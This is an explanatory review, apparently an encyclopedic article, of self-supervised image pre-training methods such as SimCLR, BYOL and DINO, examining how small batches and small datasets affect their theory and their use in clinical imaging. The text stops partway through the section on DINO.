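# Self-supervised pre-training with small datasets and small batches, and its use in clinical settings

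## What self-supervised pre-training is and why clinics want it

Self-supervised pre-training teaches an image model from unlabelled pictures, using a task that a computer can generate from the pictures themselves. The model is then trained on labelled examples, and the hope is that it will need far fewer of them. The idea is about as old as deep learning. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, date its revival to 2020 and credit it largely to very large datasets and to graphics cards with a lot of memory. They also name medicine as a field where it should be especially useful, because medical labels are so expensive. But clinics mostly lack such large datasets and graphics cards.

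### How an image model learns

The encoder is the network within the model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation. In a good representation, similar cases lie close together, so a very simple rule can separate, for example, healthy lungs from inflamed ones. ResNet-50 and ViT-S are two common encoders in this literature. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It has 23 million adjustable weights and produces 2,048 numbers per image. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. It has 21 million weights and produces 384 numbers per image.

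Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of B different images (B is the batch size), passes them through the encoder and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from what the task requires. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in those directions. The learning rate sets how far they move. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, whose size is N. In ordinary supervised training, the loss compares the output with a label, which in medicine usually has to come from a specialist.

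The learning rate usually changes during training. DINO, one of the methods described below, uses a typical schedule. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), the rate rises over the first ten epochs to 0.0005 × B/256, where B is the batch size, and then falls along a cosine curve. The peak rate is therefore 0.002 at a batch size of 1,024 and about 0.00003 at a batch size of 16. Under this rule, a smaller batch also means a lower learning rate unless researchers choose otherwise, so an experiment on batch size is hard to interpret without knowing how they set the rate.

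### One X-ray from start to finish

The training program cuts two random crops from, for example, an unlabelled chest X-ray, and may flip one, shift the contrast or add blur. These altered copies are called views, and two views of the same image form a positive pair. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and the loss is low when the two representations are alike. To keep the loss low over thousands of images, the encoder has to respond to what the views share, such as the outline of the heart, and ignore what differs between them, such as exposure or position in the frame.

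The choice of alterations thus decides what the encoder learns to ignore. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, notes that this choice depends on prior knowledge about the type of image and can considerably affect the quality of the result. For example, strong colour changes do little harm with photographs of dogs, but they may remove diagnostic information from images of stained biopsies.

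Fine-tuning follows pre-training. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 X-rays, of which a radiologist has labelled 100. Pre-training uses all 2,000. The program then adds a small output layer, which converts the representation into a probability of pneumonia, and trains both the encoder and the new layer on the 100 labelled images. Pre-training on images of the same kind as those in the target task is called in-domain pre-training. The main alternative is transfer learning, which starts from an encoder already pre-trained on other data. That data is usually a much larger set, often ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs of everyday things. A clinic can easily combine the two by starting with ImageNet weights and continuing pre-training on its own scans.

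### Collapse, and two ways round it

An encoder can make any two views match perfectly by giving every image the same representation, but it is then useless. This failure is called collapse. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) defines the matching loss as one minus the cosine similarity of the two views' representations, averaged over the batch, so a collapsed encoder reaches the minimum loss of zero. Scardecchia also describes a milder form, dimensional collapse, in which the numbers in a representation become redundant, so that a list of 384 carries only as much information as a much shorter one.

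Every method that matches views needs something to keep the representations of different images apart. Almpanakis and Kreshuk argue that nearly all existing methods rely on the batch for this, so a small batch should hurt them more than it hurts supervised training. They have an interest in this claim because they are introducing a method that doesn't rely on the batch. The claim also holds for some methods more than others.

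Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo directly push the representations of different images apart. Their loss falls when the representations of the positive pair move closer together and those of the negatives, which are views of other images, move farther away. The encoder therefore has to identify the matching view among the negatives. SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, while MoCo keeps a queue of representations from earlier steps. With few negatives, the match is easy to identify, and the encoder may succeed using only crude features.

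Negative-free methods, such as BYOL, SimSiam and DINO, compare only views of the same image. They use two linked networks and train one to reproduce the other's output, with the loss updating only the first. In BYOL and DINO, the second is a teacher network, a slowly updated average of the network in training. BYOL and SimSiam add a small extra network, the predictor, to one side only. DINO has no predictor. It shifts the teacher's output by a running average over recent batches and then sharpens it. It is much less obvious why these designs should prevent collapse than why negatives do, and for the predictor methods Scardecchia cites only an informal argument.

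Masked reconstruction, best known through the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides part of a single image and trains the network to fill in the missing part. Because it doesn't compare views, it avoids this kind of collapse, but its representations usually need full fine-tuning to match those of the other methods.

### How researchers score an encoder

Two tests leave the encoder frozen. The k-NN (k nearest neighbours) test finds the labelled images whose representations are closest to a new image's and predicts its label from theirs. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs, and *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) still reports the better result from 10 and 20 neighbours. The linear probe trains a linear classifier on the frozen representations, commonly for about 100 epochs. The third test, fine-tuning, changes the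 encoder itself and takes far more computation.

The measured gap between two pre-trained encoders can depend heavily on the test. Scardecchia's comparison on ImageNet includes a larger vision transformer, ViT-B, pre-trained once with DINO and once with MAE. Under a linear probe, DINO reaches 78.2% accuracy and MAE 68.0%, but after fine-tuning both reach 83.6%. Because enough labelled training can erase a ten-point gap, a claim that small batches lower accuracy by some number of points means little without knowing which test was used. Caron and colleagues also found that linear-probe and fine-tuning scores vary widely with settings such as the learning rate, which is one reason they also used the k-NN test.

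*Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) describes severe class imbalance as characteristic of medical datasets, with positive findings in only a small fraction of scans. This imbalance makes plain accuracy misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a disease. A model that calls everyone healthy is right 90 times, while a model that finds 8 of the 10 sick patients but wrongly flags 12 healthy ones is right only 86 times.

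Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers over the classes. The first model gets 50% (none of the sick, all of the healthy) and the second about 83%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of sick patients the model finds:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the sick patients found, FP the false alarms and FN the sick patients missed. The first model scores 0 and the second 16/30, or 0.53. With several classes, researchers usually compute F1 for each class and average. Note that 0.53 and 83% describe the same model, so a reader cannot compare an F1 from one study with a balanced accuracy from another.

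Both measures depend on the threshold that separates sick from healthy, but the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model with a high AUC can still do badly at the threshold a clinic adopts. Any of these scores may come from images that the developers held back from their own collection, or from external validation, a much harder test of the finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

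### Why clinics run short even of unlabelled images

For common examinations, the main shortage is of labels, so a hospital can pre-train on its own archive. Singh and Cirrone (2023), in *Efficient Representation Learning for Healthcare with Cross-Architectural Self-Supervision*, accept that dermatology and radiology can have enough images, but they focus on cases where images are scarce too. Some diseases are rare, and privacy rules make it difficult to share scans outside the hospital that took them. New diseases have no archived images at all. When COVID-19 appeared, decades of stored chest X-rays contained no example of it.

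Singh and Cirrone put the median dataset in autoimmune disease at 99 to 540 samples. One of their sources, *A systematic review of the applications of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Stafford, Kellermann and colleagues, 2020), found medians of 23 for type 1 diabetes, 99 for multiple sclerosis and 540 for psoriasis. Those studies used genetic data and health records as well as images, so the medians are better evidence of how few patients researchers manage to gather than of how many images a clinic holds. Datasets in imaging studies of a single cancer are similar in size, however. *Predicting Surgical Difficulty in Rectal Cancer Surgery*, a review of AI models for MRI scans, gives a median training set of 150 patients. *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical datasets and counted CT-RATE, with 25,692 chest CT scans from 21,304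 patients, among the largest. By comparison, general image models train on billions of photographs.

Memory also limits training on three-dimensional scans, because the graphics card must hold intermediate results for every image in the batch. A CT scan of 100 slices at 512 × 512 pixels contains about 26 million values, compared with about 150,000 for a colour photograph at the usual training size of 224 × 224. Almpanakis and Kreshuk say that one such scan can fill a card and limit the batch to one or two. Researchers usually cut the scan into blocks, but the batches still tend to be tiny. For example, the networks in *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) trained on cubes 96 voxels wide, with two cubes per card.

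Three-dimensional data do not always force a small batch. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) reports pre-training with cubes of the same size in batches of 512, with 128 on each of four 80-gigabyte cards. The difference is probably mostly due to the network. That project used a vision transformer that cuts each cube into 216 patches, about as many as a transformer makes from an ordinary photograph. The networks limited to two cubes per card were built for segmentation (outlining organs and tumours) and work at much finer resolution. A clinic that has one modest card and needs to process whole scans is still limited to small batches.

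### Batch size, dataset size, steps and labels

"Small data" can mean a small batch, a small dataset, a short training run or a small number of labels, and papers often shift between these meanings. The first three are related because the number of training steps is the number of epochs times N/B, where N is the number of training images and B is the batch size. Singh and Cirrone's smallest dataset has 198 biopsy images, of which 138 are used for training. At a batch size of 16, one epoch takes nine steps, the last with only ten images. The table compares this with ImageNet, at the batch size Caron and colleagues used and at 16.

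| Pre-training for 100 epochs | Dataset size N | Batch size B | Steps per epoch | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy images | 138 | 16 | 9 | about 900 |
| ImageNet, usual batch | 1.28 million | 1,024 | 1,250 | about 125,000 |
| ImageNet, small batch | 1.28 million | 16 | 80,000 | about 8 million |

The first two runs both last 100 epochs, so the encoder processes each image 100 times, but the biopsy run makes about 140 times fewer weight updates. Reaching 125,000 steps on 138 images at batch size 16 would take nearly 14,000 epochs. A batch of 1,024 is impossible because it would be more than seven times the size of the whole training set.

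This arithmetic also means that an experiment can easily change two things at once. If a researcher halves the dataset and keeps the epochs and batch size fixed, the number of steps also halves, so a worse encoder may be due entirely to too little training rather than to less varied data. Halving the batch size at fixed epochs doubles the steps, so the small-batch run gets more updates, each computed from fewer images.

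The number of labels is separate from the amount of pre-training data, because pre-training uses no labels. A clinic could pre-train on 138 images and fine-tune on all 138 with their labels, or on only 14 of them (10%). Another group could pre-train on 1.28 million photographs and fine-tune on the same 14 labeled images. Both would be fine-tuning with few labels, but only the clinic would be pre-training on little data.

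## Theory: why contrastive methods need many images in a batch

SimCLR, unlike MoCo, takes all its negatives from the current batch. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR and reported that it gains more from large batches than supervised training does. Later analyses attribute this to its loss. With few negatives, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing, and what remains points in the wrong direction on average. Both results are mathematically sound, but they do not directly predict the effect on accuracy.

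### The SimCLR loss

SimCLR makes two views of each of the B images in a batch, which gives 2B views. Each view passes through the encoder and then through a small network called the projection head, which outputs a list of 128 numbers, z. The loss is computed from z. After pre-training, researchers discard the head and use the encoder's output as the representation.

Take one view as the anchor. Its positive is the other view of the same image, and its negatives are the remaining 2(B − 1) views. The loss for this anchor is

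loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ) ],

where s₊ is the cosine similarity (from −1 to 1) between the anchor's z and the positive's z, sₖ is the similarity between the anchor and negative k, the sum runs over all the negatives, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature τ is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. The training program averages this loss over all 2B anchors. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues call it NT-Xent, and most later papers use InfoNCE, the name of the wider family.

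The fraction in brackets is the probability, p, that the model assigns to the positive among the 2B − 1 candidates. The loss is near zero when p is near 1. A model that guesses at random has a loss of log(2B − 1), which is 2.7 at a batch size of 8 and 9.0 at 4,096, so a larger batch also makes the task harder.

A training step moves the anchor's z in the direction

(q/τ) × ( z₊ − Σₖ wₖzₖ ), with q = 1 − p and wₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

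The term z₊ pulls the anchor towards its positive, and the weighted average of the negatives pushes the anchor away from the negatives. The weights wₖ sum to 1 and are much larger for negatives that closely resemble the anchor. At τ = 0.1, a negative with similarity 0.5 gets 148 times the weight of one with similarity 0. The factor q multiplies both the pull and the push.

### How a small batch stalls learning

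Suppose the positive pair has a similarity of 0.8, every negative has a similarity of 0, and the temperature is 0.1. The positive contributes exp(8), or about 2,981, to the denominator, and each negative contributes exp(0) = 1. A batch of 8 has 14 negatives, so their share of the denominator, q, is 14/(2,981 + 14), or about 0.005. A batch of 4,096 has 8,190 negatives, so q = 8,190/(2,981 + 8,190), or about 0.73. The same pair of views therefore produces a gradient about 157 times larger in the large batch. In the small batch, the model already assigns the positive a probability of 99.5%, so learning from this anchor nearly stops even though its two views still differ.

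The stall begins only as the encoder improves. The table shows q for three levels of similarity between the positives, again with τ = 0.1 and all negative similarities set to 0.

| Similarity of the positive pair | Batch of 8 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Batch size hardly affects q at the start of training. By the time the similarity of positive pairs reaches 0.4, a batch of 8 has lost four-fifths of its training signal. An encoder trained this way can stop improving once its features are just good enough to tell an image from seven unrelated ones.

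Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, derived the same factor. They write it as U divided by the sum of exp(s₊/τ) and U, where U is the sum over the negatives (14 in the small-batch example), and call it the negative-positive coupling multiplier. The name refers to q scaling the pull and the push together. When the positive is easy, q also weakens the push from negatives that could still teach the encoder something, and when the negatives are easy, it weakens the pull from an informative positive. When Yeh and colleagues plotted q for a trained SimCLR model, it clustered near 0 for small batches and near 1 for large ones. (Their discussion at one point has q going to 0 for large batches, but this is a slip, since their formula and plots both give 1.)

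Their plots confirm the direction of the effect, but the example overstates its size because real negatives do not all have similarity 0. If just one of the 14 negatives has similarity 0.5, q rises from 0.005 to 0.05. SimCLR's optimiser, LARS, also scales each layer's update according to the size of that layer's gradient, so a q that was equally small for every image would do little harm. LARS cannot correct for differences between images, however, and Yeh and colleagues found that q varies more from view to view, relative to its average, when the batch is small. A few hard pairs then supply most of the update, and the rest of the batch contributes almost nothing.

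Other derivations lead to the same mechanism. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which extends the loss to labelled data, shows that more negatives enlarge the gradient from a hard positive, and that a larger batch is more likely to contain hard examples. According to *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), the force that prevents collapse weakens in proportion as the number of negatives falls. That proportionality holds only when q is small. In the example, going from a batch of 4,096 to one of 256 cuts the number of negatives to about a sixteenth but q only to about a fifth, from 0.73 to 0.15.

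Batch size matters here only because it affects the number of negatives. With MoCo's usual queue of 65,536 negatives, q in the example would be 0.96 at any batch size. But a small dataset cannot fill such a queue with different images. With 138 training images, the queue would hold each one about 475 times, and the loss would treat old copies of the anchor's own image as negatives.

### Why the gradient is biased

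In supervised training, the batch loss is an average over images. One batch may give a poor estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset, but the errors cancel out over many batches. The errors don't cancel out in contrastive training, because the loss takes the logarithm of a batch average.

To see this, leave the positive out of the denominator. The loss for one anchor becomes

−s₊/τ + log m + log(2(B − 1)),

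where m is the average of exp(sₖ/τ) over the negatives in the batch. The last term is constant and has no gradient. The ideal loss would use M, the same average over every other image in the dataset. Averaged over many random batches, m equals M. But the logarithm is a concave function, so the average of log m is lower than log M. A standard expansion puts the shortfall at about V/(2nM²), where V is the variance of exp(s/τ) across the dataset and n is the number of independent negatives, roughly B − 1. The gradient has the same problem. The gradient of log m is the gradient of m divided by m, and although a batch estimates the top and the bottom of this fraction without bias, it does not estimate their ratio without bias. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/B.

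A made-up dataset shows how the bias affects training. Suppose that 1 image in 100 resembles the anchor, with a similarity of 0.5, and the others have a similarity of 0, with τ = 0.1 as before. Each look-alike then has 148 times the weight of any other image, so over the whole dataset the look-alikes should receive 60% of the total push. A batch of 8 contains only seven images besides the anchor, so 93% of batches include no look-alike. In the remaining batches, look-alikes receive nearly all of the push, but their average over all batches is only about 7%. With a batch of 256 the average is 53%, and with 4,096 it is almost exactly 60%. Longer training with batches of 8 would not correct this, so the encoder would keep underweighting the distinctions that are hardest to make.

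In *Why do We Need Large Batchsizes in Contrastive Learning?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume that every image has infinitely many negatives, because random alterations can produce endless views. The resulting loss does not split into a sum of independent parts, so a batch estimate of it is biased. They illustrate this with a loss that should push one score, s₁, above another, s₂. After they added random noise to the denominator, ordinary training ended with the scores almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.04, while their corrected method ended at 2.97 and 0.34. Because they chose the size of this artificial noise, the result is evidence that a noisy denominator can mislead training, but not that real batches are noisy enough to do so. They do not give a rate at which the bias falls as the batch grows.

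Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning*, do give a rate. They define a global objective, F, that contrasts each positive pair with all the other images in the dataset and all their altered copies, and ask how close SimCLR comes to a point where the gradient of F is zero. After T steps at learning rate η, the expected square of that gradient's size is at most of order

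1/(ηT) + η + 1/B.

With longer training and a smaller learning rate, the first two terms vanish, but the third leaves an error of order 1/√B in the gradient's size. This error is about 23 times larger at a batch size of 8 than at 4,096. The proof assumes that F is smooth, that the sum over the negatives is smooth and changes at a limited rate, and that a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps, does not remove the 1/B term.

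Yuan and colleagues conclude that SimCLR's error is at least of order 1/√B, but their theorem proves only an upper bound of that order. The 1/B bias in the expansion above suggests that the true error falls faster as the batch grows. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that the gaps between batch sizes shrink or disappear with longer training, which would be surprising if a large error remained however long training ran. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, have since measured gradient error directly on real datasets and found that it grows as the batch shrinks, but they used a loss without negatives, unlike SimCLR's.

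*On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows how small batches affect where images end up after training. With four images in one batch, the loss is lowest when every pair of different images has a similarity of −1/3, so that all are equally far apart. If training always splits the four into the same two batches of two, each image moves directly opposite its batch partner, to a similarity of −1. The loss does not push apart images in different batches, so two of them may end up in almost the same place. The average similarity is still −1/3, but the similarities vary much more, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this variation is what harms the representation.

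Fixed batches are an extreme case, because training programs normally reshuffle the images every epoch. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (Lee et al., 2023) established that minimising the total loss over every possible small batch gives the same ideal arrangement of representations as training on the full dataset at once. Reshuffling approximates training on every possible batch, and the approximation is better for small datasets. With 138 images and batches of 16, any two images meet about once in nine epochs, or 11 times in 100 epochs. Two ImageNet photographs in batches of 4,096 have about a 27% chance of meeting at least once in 100 epochs. A clinic with little data has few negatives per step, but its encoder compares nearly every pair of images over the whole run.

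### When more negatives stop helping

The same mathematics implies diminishing returns from larger batches. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, at a fixed temperature, the batch loss approaches a fixed limit as the number of negatives grows, apart from a logarithmic term that doesn't affect the gradient. In the look-alike example, a batch size of 256 already gave most of the benefit. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues saw accuracy level off at a batch size of around 8,192.

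A larger batch may even dilute the most useful comparisons. *Concrete Jungle* (2026), a study of how contrastive models learn to relate the parts of a scene, measured the gradient from hard negatives, which closely resemble the anchor, as a share of the pull from the positives. The share was above 0.32 at a batch size of 256 but below 0.20 at 1,024. Reducing the batch from 1,024 to 256 still lowered general performance by about 2% in relative terms, so the additional negatives evidently helped in a way that the gradient share does not measure.

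*Breaking the Memory Barrier* (2024) reports that accuracy fell at a batch size of about a million, far larger than any clinic will use. The experiments used one learning rate throughout, so the decline may only reflect poor tuning.

Evidence from speech recognition bears more directly on the theory. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which comparing each anchor with only two negatives gave better results than using more. If the stall were the whole explanation, training with two negatives should have failed badly, because q in the worked example would be below 0.001. The paper infers that large batches help for some reason other than the supply of negatives. One possible reason is that averaging over more images gives a steadier gradient, which would help any kind of training. The speech model examined in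 the paper, wav2vec 2.0, takes its negatives from the same recording as the anchor, so the batch size does not change their number.

The variety of the images in a batch matters as well as their number. *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the size of the gradient using the temperature, the similarity of the positive pairs and the spread of the batch's representations over different directions. The representations of thirty chest X-rays taken from the same angle may spread over far fewer directions than those of thirty photographs of different objects, so the number of negatives can overstate how much a model can learn from a medical batch.

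### False negatives

The loss treats every other image as a negative, even one that shows the same thing. This hardly matters in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because only about 8 of an anchor's 8,190 negatives in a batch of 4,096 images share its class.

Suppose half of the scans in a dataset show a disease. In a batch of 8, on average 7 of the 14 negatives share the anchor's class, and in a batch of 4,096, about 4,095 of the 8,190 do. A bigger batch does not reduce this proportion, because it adds same-class and different-class negatives at the same rate. Class imbalance increases the proportion. If 10% of the patients are sick, two randomly chosen scans share a class 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The loss then mostly pushes scans of healthy patients apart, although a classifier needs to group them.

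The weighting makes this worse when scans look alike. Suppose that in the batch of 8, the anchor's seven negatives from its own class have a similarity of 0.5 and the seven from the other class have a similarity of 0.2. At τ = 0.1, the first group receives 95% of the push. These negatives are also hard, so q rises from 0.005 to 0.27. Similar-looking scans relieve the stall, but the gradient they restore acts mostly against the grouping the doctor wants. Removing the bias would not help here either. Small batches neglect look-alikes, as the earlier example showed, and this may be an advantage if the look-alikes have the same disease as the anchor.

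Wei and Yuan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning* that truly distinct negatives are hard to identify when SimCLR is used on medical scans, because patients share the same anatomy. The problem is more obvious in a dataset with several slices from each scan, since neighbouring slices from one patient can be almost identical and still count as negatives.

An encoder can still learn useful features despite false negatives. To tell patients apart, it may use signs of disease along with everything else that differs between them, and a linear probe can then find those signs. False negatives should probably lower k-NN accuracy more, because k-NN depends on cases of the same class lying close together. The best evidence that false negatives hurt performance comes from work that Yuan and colleagues cite, in which choosing negatives from truly different classes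 improved results. Choosing negatives this way requires labels, or a guess at them.

### What theory cannot settle

The theorems in this section don't predict how many points of accuracy a network loses when it is trained with small batches. The bound of Yuan and colleagues concerns the size of a gradient and leaves out constants that nobody has calculated for a real network. It also applies to z, the output of the projection head, which researchers discard after pre-training. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that a linear probe scores more than ten points higher on the encoder's output than on the head's. They suspect that the contrastive objective removes useful information and that the head protects the encoder's output from this. If so, the head may also protect it from some of the damage done by a small batch.

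It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy a researcher could recover by changing the settings. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues first used a learning rate of 0.3 × B/256, and then tried 0.075 × √B. Both rules give 4.8 at a batch size of 4,096, but at 256 they give 0.3 and 1.2. The square-root rule raised the accuracy of models trained with small batches, especially in short runs, so the learning rate had caused part of the apparent drop in accuracy from small batches. At a batch size of 8, the rules would differ by a factor of about 23.

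Temperature could matter even more. If the worked example uses τ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, q at a batch size of 8 rises from 0.005 to 0.74, almost exactly its value at a batch size of 4,096 with the lower temperature. Even after dividing by the higher τ, the gradient is about 30 times larger. However, the loss discriminates less between negatives, since one at similarity 0.5 now gets only 2.7 times the weight of one at 0, instead of 148 times. Theory does not settle which effect matters more. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that 0.5 was the best of three temperatures at every batch size once training was long enough, while results at 0.1 improved as the batch grew, as expected from the formula for q. They did not test batches smaller than 256.

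At that batch size, temperature alone can change accuracy by several percentage points. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) reports linear-probe accuracies from 49.5% to 55.3% for InfoNCE at four temperatures on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In their comparisons of batch sizes down to 32, Yeh and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.07 on the smaller datasets. At those temperatures, q is especially sensitive to the number of negatives, so some of the accuracy that SimCLR lost in their small batches may be due to the temperature.

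## Theory: what BYOL, DINO and other methods without negatives take from the batch

Methods without negatives in the loss avoid both the stalled gradient and the bias of contrastive training, but other images can still affect training. In BYOL and SimSiam they do so through batch normalization, which can be replaced, and in DINO through a running average over past batches. VICReg, Barlow Twins and SwAV also use no negatives, but they compute statistics of the whole batch inside the loss, so a small batch distorts the loss directly.

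### BYOL and SimSiam

BYOL trains one network, the online network, and keeps a teacher network beside it. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, describe a training step that starts with two views of one image. The first view passes through the online encoder, then through a projection network that outputs 256 numbers, and then through the predictor, which turns these into another 256 numbers, p. The second view passes through the teacher's encoder and projection network, which output z′. The loss is

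loss = 2 − 2 cos(p, z′),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The training program then swaps the two views and adds the second loss to the first. It uses the total to update the online network only, and afterwards moves every teacher weight slightly towards its online counterpart:

teacher ← a × teacher + (1 − a) × online.

The constant a starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 by the end of training.

SimSiam, a simpler method from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), sends both views through the same network, with a predictor on one side. It treats the other side's output as a constant when computing the gradient, a step called stop-gradient.

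In BYOL and DINO, the loss for one image has no terms for other images. The batch loss is a plain average over images, so a small batch makes the gradient noisier but does not bias it, as in supervised training.

Why these methods don't collapse is harder to explain. The predictor and the stop-gradient are both essential. In Chen and He's tests, removing either one cut SimSiam's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. BYOL's accuracy fell to 0.2% without its predictor and to 0.3% when the teacher was an exact copy of the online network at every step.

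The informal argument that Scardecchia cites comes from Grill and colleagues. If the predictor is always optimal, it outputs the average of z′ over all the views that share the same online projection, and the remaining loss is the variance in z′ that this projection leaves unexplained. If the online network discards information, its projection explains less, so the loss cannot fall. A constant projection explains nothing, so training should move away from it. The argument depends on a nearly optimal predictor. In support of that condition, Grill and colleagues found that BYOL still reached 66.5% with no averaged teacher when they raised the predictor's learning rate. They also tried refitting the best linear predictor on each batch, which gave 52.5%. That variant would make the method depend on batch size again, since 8 images cannot determine a map from 256 numbers to 256 others.

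*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers a different account. It splits each output into a part that all images share and a part specific to the image, and collapse means the shared part dominates. The predictor adds a component to the gradient that points against the shared part. In a mirrored version of SimSiam that does collapse, the matching component strengthens the shared part. On this account, the predictor prevents collapse as negatives do, but it would learn what images have in common over many steps, without needing many images in each step.

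The teacher's average also runs over steps. With a = 0.996, it covers roughly the last 250, which is a fifth of an ImageNet epoch at a batch size of 1,024. In the 900-step run on 138 biopsy images, 250 steps are more than a quarter of training, so the teacher would lag far behind the online network. A shorter run needs a lower value of a, and Grill and colleagues started it at 0.99 when they cut training from 1,000 epochs to 300.

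### The dispute over batch normalisation

Grill and colleagues attribute BYOL's loss of accuracy at small batch sizes to batch normalisation, which they say is the only component of BYOL that depends on the batch size. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, and BYOL also uses it in its projection network and predictor. For each number inside the network, this operation subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. The output for one patient's scan therefore depends on which other scans are in the batch. For a batch of B images, the batch mean differs from the dataset mean by about 1/√B of a standard deviation, which is 35% at a batch size of 8 and 3% at 1,024. With a single image, the mean in the projection network is the image's own value, so subtracting it leaves zero whatever the image shows.

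Some researchers suspected that batch normalisation played a more important role. It spreads the values in a batch around zero, so each output partly describes how an image differs from the others in its batch. Matching two views of an image would then implicitly compare it with the other images. *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), a blog post by Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht of the AI company Imbue, reported that BYOL often did no better than random without batch normalisation. Fetterman and Albrecht proposed that batch normalisation supplies negatives implicitly. If so, BYOL would in effect be a contrastive method, and small batches should hurt it for the same reason that they hurt SimCLR.

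Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020), who include several of BYOL's inventors, confirmed the failure in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*. BYOL scored 0.1% with no normalisation anywhere. They then ran two tests in which no image could influence another during training.

In the first experiment, they passed one batch through the network before training, recorded the mean and standard deviation at each normalisation layer, and used these values to set the starting scales and offsets. They then removed batch normalisation and trained for 1,000 epochs. This reached 65.7%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary BYOL. In the second, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which works within a single image, and weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights. This reached 73.9%.

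The second result shows that BYOL does not need hidden negatives. The remaining gap of 0.4 points is a less exact measurement, because Richemond and colleagues also changed the learning rate and the teacher's averaging, and cut the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to a fiftieth. They think batch normalisation mainly corrects badly scaled starting weights. Bad scaling would hurt BYOL twice, because the network that is hard to train also produces the targets.

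Most of their other runs fit this explanation. Batch normalisation in the encoder alone gave 72.1% after 300 epochs, against 73.2% with batch normalisation everywhere. Without any normalisation, SimCLR also scored 0.1%, even though it has explicit negatives. They describe this failure as specific to BYOL, but their table shows it for SimCLR too. Layer normalisation, which rescales all the numbers within one image, fits less well. With it, SimCLR reached 68.0% and BYOL 0.1%, and a simple explanation based on scaling does not account for why BYOL fails there but succeeds with group normalisation and weight standardisation.

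SimSiam provides weaker evidence. Without batch normalisation in its projection network and predictor, it reached 34.6% accuracy, which is poor but not collapsed. Its encoder still used batch normalisation, however, so this test alone could not rule out hidden negatives. More informatively, SimSiam collapsed when Chen and He kept every batch normalisation layer but removed the stop-gradient, so batch normalisation is not sufficient to prevent collapse either.

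For a clinic, this means that the choice of network largely determines how much BYOL depends on the batch. If the encoder normalises each image separately, the other images affect training only through their share of the average gradient.

### DINO and its running centre

DINO's two networks each end in K = 65,536 outputs, many more than a small clinic has images. A softmax converts these outputs into probabilities, as if the networks were classifying images into 65,536 invented classes:

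student probability of class i = exp(sᵢ/0.1) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/0.1),

teacher probability of class i = exp((tᵢ − cᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((tⱼ − cⱼ)/T).

Here s and t are the outputs of the student (the network in training) and the teacher, and c is the centre, a list of 65,536 numbers. T is the teacher's temperature, which rises from 0.04 to 0.07 early in training. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σᵢ (teacher probability of i) × log(student probability of i). It is low when the student gives high probability to the classes for which the teacher's probability is high on another view of the same image.

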